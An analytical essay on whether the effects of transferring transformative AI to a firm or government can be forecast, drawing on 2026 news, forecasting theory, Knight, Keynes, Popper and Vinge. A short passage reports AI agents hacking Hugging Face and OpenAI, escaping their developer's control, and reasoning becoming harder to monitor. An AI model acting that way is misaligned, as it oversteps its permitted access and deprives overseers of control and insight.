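# Can the consequences of handing transformative AI to a large firm or government be predicted?

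## What it means to hand a powerful AI to a firm or a government

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. No system has yet had effects on that scale, but several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, are trying to build one.

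If one large firm or government gained control of such a system, who kept a job, who owned what, and perhaps who could win an election would depend on what it did. People disagree about how much of this could be predicted. Some hold that the effects of an unprecedented technology can't be forecast. Others answer that firms and governments are old institutions with long records, and that their past behaviour would still help predict what they would do with a new tool.

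The definition depends on a system's effects, not its design or measured intelligence, so nobody can be certain that a system is transformative until those effects appear. A buyer or a legislature has to act before then. When President Trump announced a federal AI task force in October 2026, he already described the technology as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, though he had also repeatedly dismissed warnings about it as a hoax.

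### What changes hands

A transfer of control is a change in who may decide what an AI system does and for whom, whether by sale, contract, law or seizure. The holder is the firm or government that has control afterwards.

The core of an AI system is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run it. Unlike a steel mill, the weights can be copied, so a government that takes a copy may leave the original owner still able to use them. Models also become outdated quickly. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that each new version of its Claude model directly accelerates development of the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. If that is right, a transfer that covers today's model but not its successors could lose much of its value before the legal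 work is finished.

Handing over an AI system can involve transferring the right to direct it, the right to its income, and its day-to-day operation, and these can go to different parties. At the wartime plutonium works at Hanford, in the state of Washington, the US Army decided what the plant was for, while the chemical company DuPont built and operated it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and there was almost no income to assign.

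Whoever directs a model can also withhold it from the public. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had asked whether some internal models could safely be released at all. At present, the firms themselves decide whether to release them.

Operating a system gives people some power over its holder, though operation looks like the least important of the three. Operators know how the system works, and they can stall or resign. A legal right to direct a model is of little use to a holder if nobody is willing to run it. But the operators' power shrinks as AI takes over their work. According to Anthropic's filing, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Engineers who no longer write most of the code may still supervise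 it, but a walkout would probably disrupt the holder less than it once would have.

### The routes

The commonly discussed routes differ in which of these they move.

| Route | Right to direct | Right to income | Day-to-day operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or merger | Moves to the buyer | Moves to the buyer; sellers who take shares as payment keep part | Usually stays with the same staff |
| Exclusive contract | Moves, within the contract's terms | Stays with the developer, who also collects the fee | Stays |
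| Equity stake | Moves only if the stake brings enough votes | Moves in proportion to the stake | Stays |
| Licensing with a veto | The power to forbid moves; the power to command stays | Stays | Stays |
| Emergency requisition | Moves, in principle for a limited time | Owners receive compensation in its place | Usually stays, under new orders |
| Full nationalisation | Moves | Moves | Moves in law; in practice much of the staff remains |

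The most familiar case is a sale, such as Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis still runs it. An exclusive contract is harder to classify because the answer depends on which uses the developer reserves or rules out. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was over such terms.

An equity stake can give a government anything from a share of profits to control of the company. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and no seat on its board, which gave it a claim on future profits but almost no say over what Intel makes. A majority stake would have amounted to buying the company. A licensing scheme gives a government no profits and no power to direct the AI's holder, but it lets the government stop the holder from training or releasing a model. Several proposals would create such a veto.

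Requisition long predates the debate about AI. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the American railways. Congress guaranteed the owners an annual payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to June 1917, railwaymen went on running the trains, and the government returned the lines in March 1920. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. A government can therefore requisition private companies, but how far it can go depends on what the legislature has authorised and on whether the courts hold a president to it.

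Full nationalisation transfers the most to the government, but it affects day-to-day operations less than the change in legal ownership suggests. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, the state bought out the owners and the same miners kept working in the same pits, many under the same managers. The government AI project that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 would need nationalisation or a contract that came close to it.

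"The government takes over the AI" describes several quite different events, and evidence about one is a weak basis for forecasting the others. The Intel stake is a poor guide to a seizure, and the railways are an imperfect guide to either because, unlike an AI, they could not be copied.

### Handing decisions to the AI itself

A separate dispute, also framed as handing over and losing control, began in November 2026 over whether people should give up decisions to AI systems, whoever owns them. According to Castro, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected a gradual handover of society's future to AI as a "terrible idea" at *The New York Times'* DealBook Summit that month. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he told companies to take into account competitive pressure and both accidental and intentional transfers of control. On 22 November Alexandr Wang,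 who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Neither man named a target, but Mills (2026) did three days later, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. She reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. That claim rests on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it deserves less weight than her on-the-record evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *The New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. He has also said that there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued in public for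 human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposes letting AI govern, but in many cases thinks it desirable to let AI carry out a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports Amodei's charge that rival executives repeat slogans about human agency without changing their products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report, and the Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

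The three men's stated positions are close. The remaining dispute is over when delegating tasks to AI amounts to letting it govern, and Amodei's line does not settle that. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already described the difficulty in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and written in his own name. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than any human could, even with AI help. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong reason to give up control to the AI, as do the owners of every competitor. Each decision to delegate makes sense on its own, but together they could leave people without effective authority over much of the economy, even though no machine rebelled and no owner wanted that outcome.

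This is a different question from who the holder is. A transfer of control runs from one set of people to another; a handover to AI runs from people to a machine. Calls for "human control" bear on the machine and leave open which humans are to have it. A dictator with an obedient AI would satisfy the demand in full. (Amodei has warned against AI-driven tyranny too, so he at least has both questions in view.)

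### Why assume an obedient system

We assume here that the AI does what its holder asks. This separates uncertainty about the AI from uncertainty about its holder. If a powerful AI pursued its own aims, it would matter much less whether a company or a government held it, and the problem would be to predict the AI. If the AI is obedient, the holder's aims are the ones that matter, and we can ask whether a firm would behave differently from a government and whether anyone could tell beforehand.

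Assuming that the AI obeys the firm or government mostly makes forecasting easier, because it removes an actor whose motives nobody knows. But someone convinced that a disobedient superintelligence would kill everyone already has a definite forecast for that case, so for them, assuming obedience makes the future harder to predict.

The events of 2026 are a reason not to assume that a powerful AI will obey the firm or government that holds it. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through long tasks without supervision, hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. The company and outside researchers later reported that its agents had escaped its control several more times, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A holder may also struggle to tell whether its AI is obeying. Developers now check much of what their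 models are doing by reading the reasoning the models write out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at DealBook that researchers may learn less from this reasoning as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it.

Assuming that an AI system obeys its holder also does not settle whose instructions it would follow when people within the firm or government disagree. A firm has a board, a chief executive and thousands of employees. A government has many more people, divided by law and often by temperament.

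Ball's company would pass any test of obedience, since its machines do what the owners ask, but the owners ask for less and less. Castro reports a similar fear from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years nobody may understand finance, politics or science. A holder in that position could still give orders, and the system would carry them out, but the holder could not judge the options it was choosing among. Assuming the AI is obedient therefore rules out rebellion but not the holder giving up control. A forecast that treats the holder as alert and well informed for decades makes a further assumption about the holder.

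### Where things stood in December 2026

The arrangements that the US government and the AI firms made in the autumn do not change any of the three rights. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors on whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not hack into or gain access to other systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times took this wording from the copy of the accord that Trump posted.

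On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its stated task is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, so its mandate is to promote the industry at least as much as to restrain it.

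*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force held its first meeting in mid-October and told the laboratories to report incidents. The force has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI. If the count began at that meeting, it ends around the middle of February 2027. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative opinion site RedState, says that the force also adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Judging by its title, the third area is the closest official Washington has come to asking who should direct these systems.

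On 3 December members of the force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set deadlines for the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's own board. These are checks, meaning people and rules that can stop the holder of a powerful AI, but they are rather weak, and the holder can leave the accord that created them.

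Rights moved to investors that autumn rather than to the state. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November, which spread claims on its income among outside investors. OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027, citing safety.

Larger transfers were still only being debated. In June and July there was talk of the US government taking equity stakes in AI firms. Stakes like the one it took in Intel would give the public a share of the profits but leave the companies in control. They might also make the government less willing to regulate, since a shareholder gains when the firm sells more. During the year, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for outright nationalisation, and the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer argued against it.

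Choosing between those positions requires predicting both what executives would do with the system if they kept it and what officials would do if they took it over. One argument for public ownership is that a government answers to voters and courts, at least where they still have force, while managers answer chiefly to shareholders. But a government already has the army, the police and the power to tax, and nationalisation would make the system's regulator its owner as well.

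## What would count as predicting the outcome

A supporter of public ownership might say that if the US government took over OpenAI, the company's AI would serve the public instead of the shareholders. Ten years after a takeover, she and her opponents could still disagree about whether it did, because no event would settle the question. A more specific claim, with invented numbers, is that if the government acquires a majority of OpenAI's voting shares by the end of 2027, there is a 40% chance that the company will be selling its most capable model to the general public on 31 December 2028, and if the government does not, the chance is 80%.

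Both claims are about the same transfer, but only the second can be checked. It specifies a variable (whether the best model is on sale), a level of detail (yes or no, not the price or number of customers), a time span, and a comparison with what would happen otherwise. Without all four, neither the claim that the consequences are predictable nor its denial has a definite meaning.

### The four conditions

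Choosing a variable is hard because a question about the future can be the wrong one to ask. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Richard Ngo (2023) lists several ways this can happen. The question may be ambiguous. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years had no view on whether digital humans would count. It may rest on a mistake, like asking the weight of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Or the true answer may be something the questioner can't yet conceive of. "Will a government holder keep people in work?" could easily be ambiguous if the state paid millions to supervise machines that need no supervision. Even the claim about OpenAI needs a rule for deciding which model is most capable.

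A forecast needs only enough detail to show how the outcomes of the options under consideration would differ. "There will be winners and losers" is a safe forecast, but it doesn't help a legislature choose because it holds under every option. A forecast of next decade's wages by county would be useful, but nobody can make one.

The time span matters partly because the people in charge change. For the first few months after a sale, the contract largely determines who gives the orders. Twenty years later, the orders may come from people who were still in school when it was signed. A forecaster can predict the first period well and the second badly, so calling the outcome "predictable" without giving a date is ambiguous.

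People most often leave out the comparison with what would happen otherwise. The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wrote that anyone who acts on purpose has to infer both what would happen without the action and what the action will change. To decide on a transfer, people need to forecast the difference between the two futures, which can be easier than forecasting either one. Nobody can say what American unemployment will be in 2035. But much of what affects it, such as recessions, wars and how good the AI turns out to be, would affect it whoever held the system, and to that extent drops out of the comparison. The difference can also be harder to forecast. People could all agree that AI will make a country richer without knowing whether it would be richer with a firm or a government in charge.

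Nobody ever observes this difference, because one of the two futures never happens. The best a forecaster can do is make a pair of conditional forecasts, like the 40% and the 80% above, and check the one whose condition comes true. Even if the 40% forecast scores well, it may be a poor guide to what the takeover itself would change. A government is most likely to seize an AI company during a war or a panic, so if the model is off the market a year later, the war or panic may be the reason.

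### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast, a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. If she puts 80% on one answer to each of fifteen yes-or-no questions and is right on eleven, her score is (11 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 15 = 0.20.

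That number means little until we know how hard the questions were. So forecasters compare it with the score of a simple rule, usually the rule of quoting the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. If half of them did, the rule says 50% every time and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score)

and hers is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. She has removed a fifth of the rule's error. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who adds nothing to the base rate has a skill of 0. If nine events in ten had gone the same way, the rule would have scored about 0.09, and the same 0.20 would be a skill of roughly −1.2, far worse than knowing nothing but the base rate.

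By this standard, a consequence is predictable if forecasters can predict it better than the simple rule does. Researchers have measured this kind of skill on many political and economic questions. They can't measure it on transfers of transformative AI, because none has happened and there may never be more than a few. A single transfer would supply many questions, such as whether the chief executive leaves or the price rises, but the answers would be correlated, so fifty of them would provide much less evidence of forecasting skill than fifty separate cases.

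### Ways of not knowing

Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting cases. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a steady proportion do, so the maker can treat the breakage as a regular cost, like wages. Counting works only when the cases are enough alike. Knight kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that people can't measure. A government about to take over an AI company faces this second kind. It can study the takeovers of the railways in 1917 and the coal mines in 1947, but such cases are few, and they differ from one another about as much as they differ from a takeover of OpenAI.

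Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked cases by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly so, and the weather is moderately so. His most uncertain cases were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. The last of these was thirty-three years away and is close to what people now ask about AI. Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters and that there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability.

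Keynes seems to have overstated how little could be known about the prospect of a European war. Germany had marched troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and an observer in 1937 had good reasons to think war more likely than not. But those reasons did not support a probability of 63% over one of 71%, and Keynes was denying that the probability could be calculated.

Keynes also described what people do instead of calculating. They assume the present will continue, treat current prices as a correct summary of the future, and copy one another. All three habits are easy to find in talk about AI. Anthropic's share price since November is the kind of price he had in mind, and he warned that valuations on so flimsy a basis can change suddenly and violently.

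In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, devised a case in which people know some of the odds but not others. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You draw one marble, and each bet pays as follows.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
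|---|---|---|---|
| I (on red) | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| II (on blue) | 0 | $1 | 0 |
| III (on "not blue") | $1 | 0 | $1 |
| IV (on "not red") | 0 | $1 | $1 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, since thirty marbles are certainly red and there might be no blue ones. Many of the same people prefer bet IV to bet III, since sixty marbles are certain to win. If such a person assigned probabilities r, b and y to the three colours, preferring I to II would mean that r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III would mean that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. No probabilities satisfy both. The urn involves what economists call "ambiguity" as well as ordinary risk, because you can list every outcome but know only some of the probabilities.

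Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is, and some experiments have found it to be rarer than textbooks suggest. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attribute it to suspicion, because people are used to bets in which whoever makes the offer knows something they don't. A government would be sensible to have the same suspicion when a firm offers to sell it an AI.

You can list everything that might be drawn from Ellsberg's urn, but in some cases you can't list the possible outcomes. Philosophers call this unawareness. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how strongly you should believe that the next object will be toothpaste too. Ngo's example is someone two hundred years ago wondering which science would be moving fastest in 2023. He would have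 gone through every science he knew without thinking of computer science. A transfer of AI could also have consequences that nobody has thought of and that no clause in the contract would cover.

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King call most of this radical uncertainty, the title of their 2020 book. In their terms, uncertainty is resolvable if you can look up the answer or describe the outcomes with a known probability distribution. It is radical if you can do neither, because you can't list the outcomes or can't give them well-founded probabilities. They object to people who produce a number anyway. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, advisers gave President Obama probabilities ranging from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the house. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he didn't know and had to decide anyway.

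### Whether there is always a probability

Another school would say that Obama had a probability even if he didn't want to assign one. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that the bets a person would accept show how strongly they believe something. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules acts as if they were weighing outcomes by a single set of probabilities.

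The betting argument starts from cases where the odds are known. In an example from *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 70 yellow ones, so a reasonable person should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a yellow marble is drawn. Now suppose the ticket pays a dollar if an AI company keeps its best model on sale after a takeover. Nobody knows the odds of that, but on Ramsey's view you still have a price for the ticket, and your prices have to be consistent with each other. If you would pay 60 cents for this ticket and 60 cents for the opposite one, a bookmaker can sell you both for $1.20 and pay you back only a dollar whatever happens. A set of bets that is certain to lose, like this one, is called a Dutch book. You are safe from it only if your prices obey the rules of probability.

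The argument assumes that you have one price, at which you would either buy or sell, but you could have two, as a currency dealer does. Someone with thin evidence might buy the ticket at 10 cents or less, sell it at 60 cents or more, and do nothing in between. Her belief is then an imprecise probability, a range from 10% to 60%. A bookmaker can't trap her either, because she accepts only bets that look fair or better under every probability in her range, and a package of bets that was sure to lose would look bad under all of them. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that its method for making Ellsberg's choices can't be exploited either. By contrast, someone with a single probability always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, so she can't decline to judge.

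Savage's proof also assumes that people can rank any two options. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that a rational person need not be able to do this, because being undecided differs from being indifferent. If a minister is indifferent between leaving an AI with a firm and buying it, a slightly lower price should make her prefer buying. If she still can't choose, she was undecided.

Those who insist on a single number also have to say where it comes from when there isn't enough evidence to determine it. The usual suggestion, spreading belief evenly over the possibilities, gives different results depending on how you describe them, and the philosopher Jake Chandler used this problem to argue for ranges. Suppose you know only that economic growth after a transfer will be between 5% and 35% a year. If you spread your belief evenly over those rates, the chance of growth above 20% is one half.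 But you could describe the same range by the time the economy takes to double, which runs from about 14 years down to 2.3. If you spread your belief evenly over the doubling times instead, the chance of growth above 20% drops to about one in eight.

Probability ranges also have a serious problem. In Elga's example, someone is offered two bets on the same event, one straight after the other. The first costs her $10 if the event happens and pays her $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees her $5. But if her range runs from 10% to 80%, she may turn down both and forgo the sure gain, because each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the range. Defenders of ranges reply that she should judge the two bets as a package. They may be right, but then the range alone doesn't tell her what to do. She also needs a rule for choosing, and the proposed rules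 give different answers.

Even a wide range of probabilities can help compare two possible holders of the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens an imprecise belief to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. Suppose the members disagree about how capable the AI will be, so their estimates of the chance of mass layoffs under a firm run from 20% to 80%, and each member's estimate is ten points lower for a government. The two ranges, 20–80% and 10–70%, mostly overlap, but all the members agree on the difference, which is what someone choosing between the firm and the government needs to know.

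Ramsey and Savage are right that a consistent person will act as if she had probabilities, but those probabilities may have no predictive value. Someone who answers 50% to each of a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions is safe from a Dutch book, and if the base rate is one half, her forecasts have no skill. So even if everyone assigns a probability to the outcome of a transfer, that isn't enough to show that people can predict it.

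### The dispute over AI

In arguments about AI, the disagreement usually appears as an objection to someone's probability estimate. Ngo imagines one person who says there is a 90% chance that AI will destroy humanity, and another who replies that nobody can forecast that so confidently. Both get frustrated, and they never discuss the reasons for the 90% estimate. He writes that his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, kept going this way.

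Ngo thinks the two sides report different things. Some people follow what he calls inside-view norms and state what their own picture of the world implies. Others follow what he calls Knightian norms and first adjust for the chance that their picture is missing something. Someone following Knightian norms who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30%. Ngo thinks the size of the adjustment should depend on evidence about the forecaster, such as how many of her earlier predictions came true. He advises saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", a claim that listeners can dispute regardless of the adjustment they favour.

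One commenter replied that unknown possibilities bear on every hypothesis equally, so they should lower our confidence in all of them without changing their ranking. If so, a government choosing who should hold the AI could ignore possibilities it hasn't thought of. But nothing guarantees that these possibilities affect every option equally. Some unforeseen consequence might arise only if the same body held both the AI and the army.

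Another commenter was willing to accept limits on prediction if someone showed where they come from. For example, an argument from physics can show that nobody, however intelligent, could predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces, but saying "There are just too many possibilities" doesn't establish a limit. That standard seems fair, and it applies to claims about firms and governments as much as to claims about machines. The commenter added that a skilled player can keep the ball in play for a long time while seeing only a few bounces ahead. This suggests that a transfer of AI needs less forecasting if people can correct it later.

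Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, writes of "the inherent unknowability of this era" in The Technium's *Our Uncertain Uncertainties*. He describes a scenario that he says is not a prediction. In it, AI keeps improving, yet in 2029 people still can't tell whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a human mind can) is possible, or whether AI has disrupted employment. They can't tell because they have had to change what they mean by "employment" and "AI" along the way, and the confusion lasts ten to fifteen years. This extends Ngo's worry about wrong questions to a whole economy. A prediction about unemployment under a government holder would be void if "unemployment" no longer had a stable meaning. Forecasters could reduce this problem by choosing narrower variables, such as the share of adults who get most of their income from wages.

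Kelly does think some things can be predicted. He expects the United States to keep losing its position as sole superpower and China to keep rising. He lists ten signs that would show readers in five years whether his scenario had come about. One is that reputable economists can't determine whether productivity has gone up or down. He also gives a base rate, telling readers they will be wrong about 19 of every 20 things they expect, but he offers no evidence for it. He is uncertain about what the 2030s will look like in general, and doesn't ask whether they would look different if a firm held the AI rather than a government.

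## The argument from novelty and superior intelligence

Kevin Kelly calls this era inherently unknowable, but he doesn't argue that it has to be. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that the future course of history in general can't be predicted. His argument applies especially strongly to a technology that could itself do research.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

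In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which a scholar can read off the next stage, as Marx thought capitalism would give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps. The first three carry the weight:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
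2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough gives two examples. Antibiotics changed history in ways nobody foresaw, and Thomas Malthus wrongly predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food. Forecasters would repeat his mistake if they predicted the results of giving a government a powerful AI but assumed that the AI would discover nothing important.

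Popper defended the second premise by saying that if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it already. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, this is true only by definition. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help forecasters much, since the article also accepts that most past discoveries were surprises and that future ones probably will be too. The premise is then a generalisation from experience, with some exceptions. For example, some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to build a set.

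*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's book, quotes his claim that neither a human scientist nor a calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he is right, a firm or government can learn what its AI will discover only by letting the AI discover it.

The third step fails if "the future course of history" means everything that will happen. New knowledge can make a detailed forecast wrong while a looser one remains correct. For example, however clever an AI is, the firm or government that holds it can't run more copies than its chips and electricity supply allow, and this limits how fast the AI could replace a country's office workers. Popper accepted this point and wrote that he had refuted predictions of historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them.

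He also allowed conditional predictions, and the paired forecasts about OpenAI's best model are conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that astronomers can also predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system, unlike society, is isolated and repeats itself. Popper's argument suggests limiting conditional forecasts about society to short periods. McDonough thinks economists might predict what a precisely specified stimulus would do to the American economy over the next few years, but not over ten years.

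Trends are a less reliable basis for prediction than they seem. Popper distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produced them. Computing has become cheaper for decades, but a government that bought most of the world's advanced chips for its own AI could raise the price for everyone else. A transfer of control changes conditions, so forecasters should be especially wary of relying on the trends it strongly affects.

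Some of Popper's critics accept his broader conclusion. In *Revisiting Popper* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Little thinks Popper misread Marx but agrees that sociology and economics can't supply general theories that predict large historical change. Richard Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible. Even if he is right, nobody has yet found such a law that would help a legislature decide who should hold an AI.

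Surprising discoveries also do not matter to a comparison between two holders if the AI would make them under either one. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would matter if a drug company would use the AI to look for cures while a defence ministry would use it to design weapons.

### Playing against a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met a different obstacle when he tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. In a passage that *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on LessWrong, quotes, he recalls the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once intelligences greater than ours exist. Applied to a transfer of AI, the argument runs:

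1. Anyone who could predict every move of a more capable agent could do as well as that agent, by making the same moves.
2. People are less capable than the AI.
3. So people can't predict all of the AI's moves.
4. The consequences of a transfer depend on those moves.
5. So people can't predict the consequences.

The first three steps are known as Vinge's Principle. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted its moves, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that this holds for chess programs only when time is short. A person with the program and enough years could work out Deep Blue's moves on paper, but nobody responsible for a transfer of AI will have that long.

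The fifth step doesn't follow. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that he can't guess Kasparov's next move or tell it from an ordinary grandmaster's, but he would still bet on Kasparov to win.

*Vingean uncertainty* explains how this is possible by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary second machine. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. A program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both machines, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably has a purpose you missed. You can forecast the result because you know that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to a win, and no list of probabilities for single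 moves contains that information.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

### When the player works for someone else

The rules of chess fix what counts as winning, but an obedient AI gets its aims from the firm or government that controls it. A forecaster therefore has to know what that firm or government wants, and knowing this matters more as the AI improves.

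In an invented example, there is a 60% chance that a government holding the AI will want cheaper electricity, and a 40% chance that it will want more expensive electricity, to raise money from the state power company. With ordinary tools, governments are bad at getting either result, so the chance that electricity becomes cheaper is 55% if the government wants that and 45% if it wants the opposite. The overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%. With a powerful AI, the two chances might be 95% and 5%, which would raise the overall forecast to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%.

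On these numbers the forecaster has gained very little, because her expected Brier score is 0.24 and always answering 50% would score 0.25. With a capable enough AI, a forecast about electricity depends almost entirely on knowing what the government wants. If she could find that out, her expected score would fall to about 0.05. If the government had only ordinary tools, the same discovery would leave her score near 0.25.

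The aims of real holders are harder to identify than this. A firm may want profit, a good reputation and the fulfilment of its founder's youthful ambitions, with no fixed way of weighing them against each other. In a government, the finance ministry may want cheap power while the defence ministry wants the same chips for itself. Aims also change. Yudkowsky's friend would turn the car round on hearing that her child was in hospital, and an election can bring in a government with different aims. Some holders may not know their own aims yet. No large employer has had to decide whether to keep its staff when it could do without all of them, so employers' past conduct is weak evidence of what they would choose.

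Even a forecaster who knows the aim exactly may fail to predict the methods, which matter to everyone else. If a government told its AI to halve burglary, you could be fairly confident that burglary would fall, but you couldn't tell whether this would come from better street lighting or a camera in every home. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice playing a chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Outside chess, the main thing stopping a holder from doing the equivalent is the law, so far as someone can enforce it.

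A forecaster can predict some of the means a holder of transformative AI will use without knowing the holder's aims. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people who find a huge alien machine and recognise cables for carrying electricity, though they have no idea what the machine is for. A forecaster can similarly predict that almost any holder would want more chips and power, protection against theft of the weights, and continued control of the system. Some of these predictions are worrying, but they apply to a firm and a government alike, so they don't help much in choosing between the two.

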